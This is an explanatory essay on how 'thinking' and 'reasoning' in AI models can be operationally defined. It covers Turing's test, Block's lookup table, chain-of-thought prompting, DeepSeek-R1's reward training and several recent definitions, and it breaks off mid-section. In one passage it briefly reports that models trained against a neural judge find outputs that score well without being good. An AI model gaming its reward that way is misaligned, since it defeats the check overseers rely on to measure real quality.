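# Operational definitions of "thinking" in AI, and the risks of anthropomorphic language about what models can do

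## Operational definitions and reasoning models

Language models are computer programs that generate text. Since 2024, developers have also offered reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of text before giving an answer. Companies, researchers and journalists now often say that these systems think, reason, plan and understand, as in "The model thought for two minutes and solved it." Whether such statements are true depends on what counts as thinking or understanding, and the people who make them often don't specify this.

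The sentence about the two minutes may mean that processors in a data centre were busy for two minutes before the answer appeared, which a clock can measure. It may mean that the model generated several thousand words of working, which anyone with access to the text can count. It may also mean that the model can solve problems of this sort. One success is weak evidence for that claim, and the natural check is to test the model on more problems. Or it may mean that something went on in the model like what goes on in a person who thinks, and there is no agreed check for that. The sentence can mislead because a speaker can vouch for the clock reading while a listener hears the claim about a mind.

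Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, trace much of the confusion over AI reasoning to researchers who claim to measure or improve reasoning without defining it. To fix this, they propose operational definitions, which physicists and psychologists have long used.

### What an operational definition buys

An operational definition states the procedure for deciding whether a term applies. The idea goes back to the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who met the problem in his own laboratory when he produced pressures so high that every known gauge broke down and he needed another way to measure them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) took length as his main example. To find the length of a house lot, one lays a measuring rod along it end over end and counts. Bridgman held that the concept of length contains nothing beyond such operations. Physicists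 can't lay a rod along a fast-moving street car or between the earth and a star, so they use other procedures there. Bridgman argued that, strictly, each procedure defines its own concept and should have its own name. He would let physicists keep the single word "length" for practical purposes, provided the procedures give the same number wherever both work.

With an operational definition, two people who disagree can run the procedure and look at the result. Bridgman's rule also helps identify words that have come to stand for several things, such as "thinking time", which an engineer can measure in seconds or in the amount of text generated. These two quantities rise together on one machine, but running the same model on faster chips reduces the seconds without shortening the text.

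Psychologists adopted the method eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. This is a good operational definition because anyone with a watch can apply it, but it can be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that a theorist who uses "hunger" to mean the body's need for food will not accept hours since feeding as a substitute, because they don't account for the energy the animal has spent. Two rats that ate at noon get the same score at six, even if one has been running on a wheel all afternoon.

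A strict follower of the early Bridgman cannot make this complaint. If the procedure is the whole meaning of the word, then the procedure is valid by convention and cannot be wrong, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies. A measure can be bad only if the word means more than the measure. Most philosophers gave up operationalism as a theory of meaning for this and related reasons. Psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools that specify what a researcher will count as a sign of hunger.

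The rat example lacks what Cronbach and Meehl call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. They illustrate the concept with an invented test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because other explanations are possible. X may measure academic ambition, for example, and ambitious students may sweat over exams. The investigator therefore collects more results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition now looks like an unlikely explanation. The case for anxiety rests on all these results together, including the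 near-zero correlations.

A crude first definition does no lasting harm if people are willing to revise it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first accepted it because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Those readings then proved so much more regular than touch that the thermometer replaced touch as the standard.

Lawrence and Maasch object that many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, use a correct final answer as a proxy for reasoning, although a system can also reach a correct answer by recall or guessing. Their slides for a later version of the paper, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), quote the American Psychological Association's entry on operational definitions, which gives three ways to measure anxiety: a test score, withdrawal from a situation, or activation of the sympathetic nervous system. A person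 who looks calm but has a racing heart would be anxious by one of these measures and not by another. Similarly, definitions of reasoning based on output, score or process can classify the same system differently.

### Turing's game

The best-known attempt to define thinking operationally for machines is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He refused to settle it by how people commonly use the words, since that would make it a matter for an opinion poll, and replaced it with a question about a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help. Turing's replacement question is whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often when a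 machine takes the man's part.

Turing made two separate forecasts. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This second forecast is about vocabulary, so no performance in the game could confirm it. It has come half true, since people do speak of machines thinking but are still contradicted in print.

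In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy treated Turing's imitation game as a definition of thinking and praised it for being operational, but they also identified a flaw. In principle, a machine could pass by looking up suitable replies in a vast table covering every possible course of the conversation. Hardly anyone would say that such a machine thinks, so the test can give the wrong result even though its procedure is exact.

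The philosopher Jack Copeland denies that Turing meant the imitation game to define thinking. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) notes that Turing called the game a "criterion" and said in a 1952 broadcast that he did not want to define thinking. Turing also allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose, because it thinks so differently from a person. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, also concludes that the game cannot be a definition, because success in it is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Copeland answers the objection about a lookup table by saying that the table could exist only in an imaginary world, while Turing needed his criterion to hold for machines that somebody could build.

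The textual case against calling the imitation game a definition is strong. Still, the game has the part of an operational definition that matters here, a stated procedure whose outcome counts as evidence for "thinks". Copeland's answer to the lookup-table objection depends on how open that procedure is. It works for free conversation, where there are far too many possible exchanges to list in a table, but not for a fixed exam. A table of answers to a few hundred known questions fits on any phone, and a language model's training data may contain both the questions and the answers.

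### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters θ, often many billions of numbers, so as to make the quantity

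$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

small over an enormous body of text, where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. In words, the adjustments raise the probability of the text that people really wrote. To generate new text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. A sonnet and a proof come out of the same loop.

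The training distribution is the probability distribution from which researchers treat a model's training examples as drawn. This is an idealisation, since developers gather web pages, books and code without sampling them at random. It is useful because it lets researchers ask whether the training data would have contained questions like a given test question often, rarely or practically never. Until they know this, they can conclude little from a model's correct answer.

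A language model often gives better answers if it writes out some working first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that users can get a model to do this without further training by placing a few worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the example contained only the answer, the model output 27. When it included the steps, the model output 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT (OpenAI) and PaLM (Google) models in the study. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

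Two of the control experiments bear on the sentence about the two minutes. In one, the model had to output a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. In the other, it gave the steps only after the answer. In both, accuracy was about the same as without any steps. For those models, then, extra computation alone did not help, and the steps had to be written in words before the answer to improve accuracy.

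Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the text resembles a solution and could be called one, but they prefer "chain of thought" because the text mimics the steps a person would go through. They say it remains an open question how to fully explain the computation behind an answer. A more neutral term is "intermediate tokens", meaning whatever text the model generates between the question and the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should stop using mental vocabulary for this text.

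A reasoning model generates intermediate tokens without worked examples in the prompt because its developer has trained it further to do so. In this training, the model usually makes several attempts at a question with a checkable answer, a program checks and scores each final answer, and an update to the parameters makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

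DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the recipe in unusual detail. The Chinese company started from its ordinary language model and trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model generated 16 outputs. An output earned reward for a correct final answer, which for mathematics meant a match with the known result and for code meant passing a set of tests, and also for putting its parts in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

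$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format, 4 have the right answer, and a right answer is worth 1. Each correct output gets a value of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6, and the update makes correct outputs more probable and incorrect ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, every value is zero and the question contributes nothing to this comparison. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

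That reward does not depend on whether the steps are right. An output that contains a mistake but ends in the correct number gets the same positive value as a flawless derivation, and the value applies to the whole output, including the mistake. DeepSeek's researchers chose this design deliberately. They did not want to hold the model to human patterns of reasoning, and they avoided using a second neural network as a judge because, in their experience, the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. Other developers have tried rewarding individual steps, but Kambhampati and colleagues describe checking the final answer, with no guarantee about the steps, as typical.

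The released model, R1, was trained slightly differently from R1-Zero. R1-Zero's intermediate tokens mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, although this slightly lowered performance. In a later stage of training, DeepSeek also scored the entire output for safety, including the intermediate tokens. These rewards make the text more readable and less harmful, but they do not measure whether its logic is sound.

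### "Thinking" as a label

In this engineering work, "thinking" became a technical term. The template that DeepSeek used for every training question describes an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. It requires the model to put its intermediate tokens between opening and closing "think" markers, and DeepSeek used a format reward to enforce this. When DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's "thinking time" rose during training, the graph plots the average response length in tokens.

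Commercial products brought the word "thinking" to the public. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in 2024, hid its intermediate tokens and displayed a summary under a line showing how many seconds the model had "thought". In 2025 Anthropic sold "extended thinking" as a mode of its Claude models, Google let developers set a "thinking budget" for Gemini, and OpenAI's programming interface had a "reasoning effort" setting. A thinking budget limits the number of tokens the model can generate before it answers, while an effort setting makes it generate more or fewer of them.

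Used this way, "the model is thinking" has a good operational definition. It means that the software has passed the opening marker and has not yet reached the closing one. The statement is then true whatever text appears between the markers, even gibberish, which is Gillies's point about procedures that are valid by convention. "The model reasons" is a further interpretation, of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to defend with evidence, and the label on the marker is not evidence for it.

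## Defining reasoning by output, by score or by process

To defend the claim that a model reasons, one first has to say what would make it true. Surveys of the field don't help much. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) defines reasoning twice. In the introduction, it is a cognitive process that uses evidence, arguments and logic to reach conclusions or judgments. A page later, it is the process of thinking about something logically and systematically, using evidence and past experience. Neither definition comes with a procedure for applying it to a model. The second also defines reasoning as a kind of thinking, so it does little to help a reader who wants to know whether models think.

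Huang and Chang's survey also lists several kinds of reasoning. In deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all mammals have kidneys and all whales are mammals, then all whales have kidneys. Induction generalises from observations. Abduction picks the best explanation, as when a puddle under a car that won't start suggests a leaking radiator. Huang and Chang also separate formal reasoning, which follows rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and common sense and may be less reliable. They report that papers on language models usually use "reasoning" in the informal sense but don't always say so. They focus on "informal deductive reasoning", in which true premises still guarantee the conclusion. It is hard to see how intuition and common sense could guarantee a conclusion. They add in a footnote that their use of the word "reasoning" does not imply that models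 can reason.

Because "reasoning" is so loosely defined, researchers can reach opposite verdicts on similar models. Huang and Chang quote two papers from 2022. Kojima and colleagues called language models "decent zero-shot reasoners", meaning that the models could do reasoning tasks without worked examples. Valmeekam and colleagues found the models' performance far from acceptable on planning and reasoning tasks that people find easy. The two groups used different tasks, so they could both be right about what they measured.

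Most current definitions identify reasoning with the text a model generates, its test scores, or a kind of computation.

### Text before the answer

The simplest definition depends only on the output text. In *LLM Reasoning*, a Stanford lecture, Google DeepMind researcher Zhou (2025) labels the "intermediate steps / tokens" between the input and the output as reasoning. In one example, the task is to join the last letters of the words "artificial intelligence". An output that names the last letter of each word before joining them contains reasoning, but one that gives only "le" does not. In *Reasoning LLMs*, a lecture at City University of Hong Kong, Po (2026) attributes to Zhou the definition of reasoning as "the presence of intermediate tokens between the question and the final answer".

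Anyone can apply this definition by looking at the output. Zhou also has a mathematical reason to care about intermediate tokens, which comes from work with three colleagues comparing transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer of fixed size can also solve it by generating a number of intermediate tokens roughly proportional to T. A transformer that has to answer without intermediate tokens needs a huge number of layers or cannot solve the problem at all. The theorem applies to a transformer with suitable parameters, which training may not find, and the tokens have to carry the right intermediate results.

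Zhou's definition puts no such condition on the tokens. In another of his examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. Zhou shows three responses to the question of how much she makes. Two arrive at $18. The third sets up the correct expression, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but evaluates it as $26. All three have intermediate steps, so all three count as reasoning under this definition. One could call the $26 response bad reasoning, but the definition doesn't provide a standard for judging that.

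Zhou's remedy for such errors is to generate many responses and keep the most frequent answer, here $18. The justification is that the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over all the intermediate texts r that could lead to it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid r, x)$$

*From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an equivalent formula as a formalisation of reasoning. But the formula is a general law of probability that holds for any text a model generates before its answer, even text unrelated to the question. It explains why sampling helps but doesn't specify which texts are reasoning.

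The definition is also hard to apply to a model as a whole, because one model can produce text with and without intermediate tokens. In one of Zhou's questions, a child has 3 apples, the father has 2 more than the child, and the model must give the total. When the software always picks the most probable next token, the model outputs "5 apples", which is wrong. Some of the model's other possible outputs work through the steps and reach 8. Another is only "We have 8 apples in total", which is correct but involves no reasoning under this definition. The model's parameters are the same in every case, so "reasons" describes a particular output. Zhou nevertheless concludes that "Pretrained LLMs are ready to reason". A later slide has the phrase "human-like reasoning process", but intermediate tokens in an output do not show that the process is human-like.

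Other teachers have varied the definition. Raschka, introducing a programming book, defines reasoning as the model's ability to produce intermediate steps before a final answer. The National University of Singapore lecture *Reasoning in LLMs Part1* (2026) requires that the steps combine reusable operations. To total a shopping bill, for example, one reads off the quantities and prices, multiplies each line and adds the results. The multiplying and adding stay the same if the prices change or the bill is in another language. This standard is stricter and harder to check, because two outputs may both contain the word "multiply" while the model does quite different things to produce them. An observer would need to know about the computation as well as the text.

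Lawrence and Maasch argue that intermediate text is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning. A theorem prover can derive a result without writing any English, and they cite neuroscientific evidence that people may not need language for deduction or mathematics either. Someone who writes down a daydream, meanwhile, produces a long series of steps that need not follow from one another.

### Passing reasoning tests

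In practice, researchers mostly judge reasoning by whether the answers are right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) noted that earlier surveys of reasoning in language models focused on performance. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still describe judging outputs on carefully designed tasks as the typical method. By this standard, a model reasons if it does well on reasoning benchmarks. Few papers state that as a definition, but Lawrence and Maasch infer it from papers that report "strong reasoning performance" without defining reasoning.

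There is a case for defining reasoning by output or score. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, grants that models do not think exactly like humans, but argues that the answer to whether they reason changes "if we view reasoning purely as a functional process", since the result is still successful problem-solving. Someone who wants a tax form filled in correctly may have no reason to care about anything but the result. Scores also let two laboratories compare results, which the definitions in Huang and Chang's survey do not.

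Lawrence and Maasch define a reasoning task as one that would require the average person to reason if they had not seen it before. Such a test works for people because they cannot memorise thousands of answers. Most people would have to work out what day of the week 9 March 1874 fell on, but a printed calendar for 1874 gives the answer with no working. A test with good construct validity for people can therefore have poor construct validity for machines.

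Scores can also mix reasoning with other things. Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. By this definition, a model that gives the wrong birth year for a composer may have failed at reasoning, although it may only lack a fact. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, defines reasoning more broadly still, as the ability to transform information in a structured way to derive conclusions, solve multi-step problems, generalise across contexts or generate coherent intermediate inferences. Because any one of these abilities is enough, two models could both qualify without having any in common.

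### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block built the old objection about a lookup table into a full argument against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the other person types in a conversation.

1. A typed conversation of limited length, say an hour, can go in only finitely many ways, because nobody can type more than so many characters in an hour.
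2. The sensible conversations among them therefore make a finite list, which programmers could in principle write out and store.
3. A machine could search the list for conversations that begin as the present one has begun, pick one, and type its next line. It would respond sensibly to anything.
4. This machine is not intelligent. Block gave it the intelligence of a toaster and credited whatever intelligence it showed to its programmers.
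5. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its responses.

The usual objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that it could not exist. Even if only ten words made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10^100 possible sequences of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Copeland defended Turing's game on these grounds. Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be conceivable. Anyone who amends the definition to exclude machines that use impossibly large tables accepts Block's point, because the amended definition refers to how the machine works.

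A defender of the conversational test can still make the weaker claim that, among machines that somebody could build, sensible conversation is good evidence of something more than lookup, whatever "intelligence" means. That seems right, but it treats conversation as evidence rather than as a definition.

Block wrote about intelligence, but his machine poses the same problem for defining reasoning by output or by score. If its stored replies include lines of working, the machine outputs intermediate tokens and so reasons by Zhou's definition. Block's machine would need an impossibly large table, but a short program that prints a stored solution to the question about Janet's eggs, steps included, would also qualify. A table of stored answers would meet the definition by score too, because it gets full marks on any benchmark with a fixed list of questions.

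Test designers can rule out a lookup table by drawing questions from a very large range. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, more than any machine could store with their products, so a system that multiplies random pairs correctly must be calculating. However, a pocket calculator with a long enough display can do that too, and people disagree about whether a calculator reasons, so the dispute is then about which kinds of calculation count as reasoning.

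### Exact rule application

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, the revised version of *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define reasoning by what happens between the question and the answer. In their account a system reasons by applying rules to beliefs and evidence, step after step, to get new beliefs. At step t the system is in a state with three components:

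$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle$$

The beliefs $B_t$ are information the system started with or generated in earlier steps. The evidence $E_t$ is information from outside the system. The rules $R_t$ are the operations available at that point. "Belief" is a technical term here, and a stored number can count as a belief. Lawrence and Maasch do not claim that reasoning implies understanding or consciousness.

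A local rule $r^L$ produces new beliefs. A meta rule $r^M$ changes the rules themselves, or leaves them as they are:

$$B_{t+1} = r^L(B_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad R_{t+1} = r^M(R_t, B_{t+1}, E_{t+1})$$

Programmers may write the rules by hand, or a system may learn them from data, so neural networks are not disqualified from the start. The full algorithm is a loop in which the system takes in any new evidence, selects and applies a local rule, selects and applies a meta rule, records the step in a trace, and checks whether it has met a stopping rule.

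A small deduction shows how the parts fit together. The evidence is three premises, all supplied at the start: Moby is a whale; if Moby is a whale, Moby is a mammal; if Moby is a mammal, Moby has kidneys. The system starts with no beliefs. One local rule, modus ponens, adds a conditional's conclusion to the beliefs whenever the system has both the conditional and the statement it begins with. Another local rule does nothing. The only meta rule leaves the rules unchanged. The system stops when "Moby has kidneys" is among its beliefs.

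| Step | Local rule selected | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | modus ponens | Moby is a mammal |
| 2 | modus ponens | Moby is a mammal; Moby has kidneys |

Both steps are valid in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, since each new belief comes from applying one of the available rules to what was in the state. They require the application to be exact, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". Validity does not depend on truth. If the second premise were "if Moby is a whale, Moby is a fish" and the third were "if Moby is a fish, Moby has gills", the same two steps would validly yield the false belief that Moby has gills. A step is sound if it is valid and everything it relies on is also true. A system that makes a lucky guess that Moby has kidneys has a true belief, but it did not get that belief by modus ponens.

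Wu and colleagues use "valid" differently. They call a reasoning episode valid if each step depends only on the input and the earlier steps, and if the answer is faithful to the task and correct. A language model automatically meets the first condition because it generates each token from the text so far, so validity depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. The deduction about gills is valid by Lawrence and Maasch's definition but not by Wu and colleagues'.

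*Beyond Reasoning Zombies* took its title from the systems that fall short of this standard, though the 2026 version dropped the term from its title. A reasoning zombie behaves like a reasoner but lacks a valid reasoning process. The name adapts the philosophers' zombie, an imagined being that acts like a conscious person but has no inner experience. Lawrence and Maasch consider a perfect reasoning zombie, one that matches a true reasoner in every circumstance, purely theoretical, but they hold that imperfect ones already exist. They do not say whether today's reasoning models are among them.

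### Random rules and levels of description

In the Moby example, something had to select modus ponens over the rule that does nothing. If a coin flip had made each selection, the system would need four steps on average instead of the two in the table, but every step would still be valid. Lawrence and Maasch openly accept that the process remains valid even if the selector chooses at random, chooses in order to do harm, or chooses to do nothing forever. Their informal definition of reasoning includes "selecting and applying" rules, but their formal one treats the selector as part of the reasoner and leaves it out of the reasoning.

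Lawrence and Maasch's definition is consistent with earlier accounts of reasoning. The philosopher John Broome holds that reasoning is correct if rationality permits it, even when rationality does not require every step. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote that "search is centrally concerned with discovery, reasoning with proof". A student who finds a proof by trying rules at random still has a valid proof. But when people say that a model reasons well, they usually mean that it finds the useful step. A computer that plays random legal moves follows the rules of chess but loses almost every game. Lawrence and Maasch themselves write that agency, intelligence or creativity may be involved when a system selects its rules. Their definition describes correct derivation well but leaves out much of what interests people about reasoning models.

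A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide which rules to look for. To produce a token, a computer runs a forward pass, which uses the model's parameters to calculate the probability of each possible next token, and software then picks one. This whole procedure can count as a rule, because Lawrence and Maasch allow rules that involve chance. The computer follows it exactly every time, so by this description a language model always reasons validly, even when it outputs nonsense.

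An example in Lawrence and Maasch's own appendix supports the same conclusion. It is a very simple language model that counts how often each word follows another in a body of text and always outputs the most frequent successor. Its rules are the formulas for estimating those frequencies and picking the largest. They conclude that the process is valid even if the resulting sentence is false. They describe large language models as a more complex instance of next-token prediction, and say that what matters is whether such rules are sound for the intended use.

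The response that gave $26 for Janet's eggs is valid when described as next-token prediction, because the computer did the network's arithmetic and picked tokens by the stated procedure, but invalid when described as school arithmetic, because 2 × 9 is not 26. The model is therefore a reasoner under the first description and a reasoning zombie under the second, and the definition does not specify which description to use.

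Block's machine also passes, because "find the conversation so far and return the stored reply" is a rule in the required form and the machine applies it without error. Lawrence and Maasch discuss an even simpler program, which answers "4" to every question. They concede that it vacuously meets their standard, and say that fitting the formal definition is not necessarily meaningful. Usefulness and soundness must be required separately, and in their reporting checklist they ask for a process that is useful and nontrivial.

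The definition still has value, but it makes "this model reasons" an incomplete claim until someone names the rules. "This model applies the rules of addition exactly to numbers of up to twenty digits" is complete. One wrong sum would refute it, but no number of correct sums would prove it, because the next one could be wrong. Lawrence and Maasch quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. Proving that a model follows a rule exactly would require examining its computation, which is easy for a ten-line program and very hard for a network with billions of parameters.

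Exactness is also a harsh standard. A mathematician who drops a minus sign once in a hundred pages applies the rules of algebra only most of the time. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about natural intelligence, but a general definition of reasoning would be hard to accept if it excluded every careful person who sometimes makes a mistake. This is a reason to measure how closely a system follows a rule as well as whether it ever breaks the rule.

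### Højer's Markov argument

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) proposes such measurements but uses them to argue that language models do not reason. He starts from Markov processes, in which the probabilities for what happens next depend only on the present state. A language model fits this description if the state is the text in its context window, the recent tokens that it can take as input. Højer calls the model a Markov kernel, a function $\kappa_\theta$ that assigns to each context $x$ a probability distribution $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ over the next token.

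He then asks how stable this function is under changes that should not matter. Let T be a set of changes to a text that preserve its logic, such as swapping apples for pears throughout a problem. The model is approximately transformation-invariant if, for every change t in T,

$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon_T$$

Here V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer and 0.1 to one wrong answer when a problem is about apples, and 0.8 and 0.2 when the same problem is about pears. The distance is 0.1. The model passes if the tolerance $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.15 and fails if it is 0.05.

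Højer's other measure, inferential invariance, concerns particular rules of logic. Whenever a rule r leads from a text x to a conclusion y, the model should give that conclusion a probability close to 1:

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

This should still hold when someone rewords the text in a permitted way. After "All mammals have kidneys. All whales are mammals. So all whales have", a model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "kidneys". It then satisfies the condition for this example if $\delta_r$ is at least 0.03. With both tolerances at zero, the model would behave exactly as the rule requires on every input, which is as close as behaviour can come to Lawrence and Maasch's exactness.

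The measures need changes before anyone could use them widely. A model that divides its probability between "kidneys" and "two kidneys" scores badly without making a logical mistake, so a tester would have to group continuations that mean the same thing. A reasoning model usually starts its working right after the question, so the tester would have to use the probability of the final answer, summed over all the working that might come before it. The tester could estimate this by running the model many times. Højer gives no measured values for either tolerance. He plans to train small transformers on synthetic data whose logical structure he controls.

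He argues, roughly, that language models do not reason because definitions of reasoning require it to be logical and systematic. On his account, a language model is a Markov kernel that training has fitted to the statistics of a body of text, and nothing in its architecture or training objective enforces a rule of logic. Any invariances it has are regularities picked up from the data, and experiments show that they often break down. He concludes that "inference", in the statistical sense, is a better word than "reasoning" for what the model does.

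The Markov description adds little to this argument, because it fits almost any computer. A laptop has finite memory, and the current contents of that memory, together with its input, determine what the laptop does next. That makes it a Markov process too, one in which most of the probabilities are 0 or 1. A laptop running a theorem prover applies rules of logic strictly and is still a Markov process. Lawrence and Maasch explicitly allow reasoning in which each step depends only on the state before it.

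The size of the kernel matters as well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible full contexts is

$$50{,}000^{100{,}000} \approx 10^{469{,}897}$$

A table with a row for every possible input would be too large to exist, as Block's machine would be. The model has to compute its probabilities from a far smaller set of parameters, and the kernel, which only pairs inputs with outputs, does not specify how. In principle, the same kernel could describe a lookup table or a program that derives every answer by modus ponens. Block argued that matching inputs to outputs cannot show that a machine is intelligent, and by the same reasoning, describing a model as such a match cannot show that it does not reason.

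Højer also points out that a model uses the same kernel for every token, whether the token is part of the intermediate text or the answer. But using the same kernel repeatedly can change what a system can do. He accepts that generating intermediate text makes a model strictly more expressive, meaning that it can compute things a single pass cannot, in line with the theorem Zhou cites.

The remaining argument, about training, is better. Predicting text does not guarantee logical consistency, but a training objective can produce a mechanism that it does not specify. A network trained to predict the answers to many sums might memorise them or implement addition, and only examining the trained network can settle which happened. Højer also describes the model as optimised to give the most likely next token for a body of text. This omits the later training of reasoning models, which rewards correct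 final answers. That training does not enforce logic at each step either, but it does more than fit the model to what people have written.

His tolerances are useful whichever side is right. They let a researcher state that a model follows a named rule, over a named range of inputs, to within a certain error, and others can check the figure without first agreeing on what reasoning is. The range of inputs matters most, because if it is small enough to store, a lookup table would pass with both tolerances at zero. To rule this out, a tester needs questions whose answers the model could not simply have retained from its training. This is the idea behind defining reasoning as reaching conclusions beyond the training distribution.

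## Defining reasoning as reaching conclusions beyond the training distribution

A language model reasons, under this definition, if it reaches correct conclusions on questions that its training distribution would rarely or never produce. The definition is meant to separate working out an answer from recalling it. A student who has memorised the proof that there are infinitely many primes can write it out in an exam and still be unable to prove anything else, so a teacher who suspects this sets a problem that wasn't in the course.

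*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes correctly answered problems from MGSM, a set of school math questions in several languages, without producing any intermediate tokens. The models might have computed the answers internally or recalled them from training. To tell the two apart, the researchers edited the questions. Recall is the likely explanation if a model still gives the old answer after an edit that changes the right one, or if it starts to fail after an edit that only rewords the question.

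Some researchers come close to stating this definition. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, describe human reasoning as "extrapolating from their existing knowledge to unfamiliar scenarios and generating new knowledge". *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) links intelligence to generalisation, which it similarly describes as "applying finite learned experience to structurally novel situations". Neither phrase specifies how unfamiliar a case has to be. An old problem with new numbers might count as an unfamiliar scenario, while new knowledge might mean a theorem that no mathematician had proved.

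### Four senses of "beyond"

Suppose a model's training data contains many worked multiplications of numbers with up to three digits, and many worked additions, but no problem that combines the two. A test question can go beyond this data in at least four ways.

A conclusion beyond the training data can be a new instance of a familiar problem, such as 47 × 89 when the data includes 47 × 88 and thousands of other two-digit products but not this one. Such an instance is still within the training distribution, because the process that produced the other products could easily have produced it. Developers routinely test models on new instances by holding some examples back from training. Correct answers on these examples show that the system isn't just looking up stored answers, but it could still be recalling that 47 × 88 = 4,136 and adding 47.

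A problem outside the training distribution can be a new combination of familiar parts. For example, the training data might cover multiplication and addition separately, but not problems that combine them, such as (47 × 89) + 36.

A problem outside the training distribution can require a longer solution than any in the training data. For example, multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes nine single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes 400. A model can't solve such a problem by adapting a remembered solution to a similar one, because the training data contains no similar problems.

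The conclusion can also be new to everyone, which can be very easy or very hard to achieve. Almost certainly nobody has ever multiplied two particular twenty-digit numbers picked at random, but a calculator with a long enough display finds their product at once. People who ask for new knowledge usually mean something more like the method Anatoly Karatsuba found in 1960 as a student in Moscow. It multiplies long numbers using far fewer single-digit multiplications than the school method, although the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had conjectured that no substantially faster method existed.

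Whether a conclusion is new to everyone is a poor test of reasoning. Karatsuba found his multiplication method first, but a student who rediscovers it today without having read about it has reasoned as well as he did. The other three senses of novelty concern whether the conclusion is new to the solver, which bears on whether the solver recalled it.

### Bhatt's two conditions

A more exact version comes from Bhatt (2025), in *Bhatt Conjectures*. A system reasons about a class of problems, on this account, if and only if it meets two conditions:

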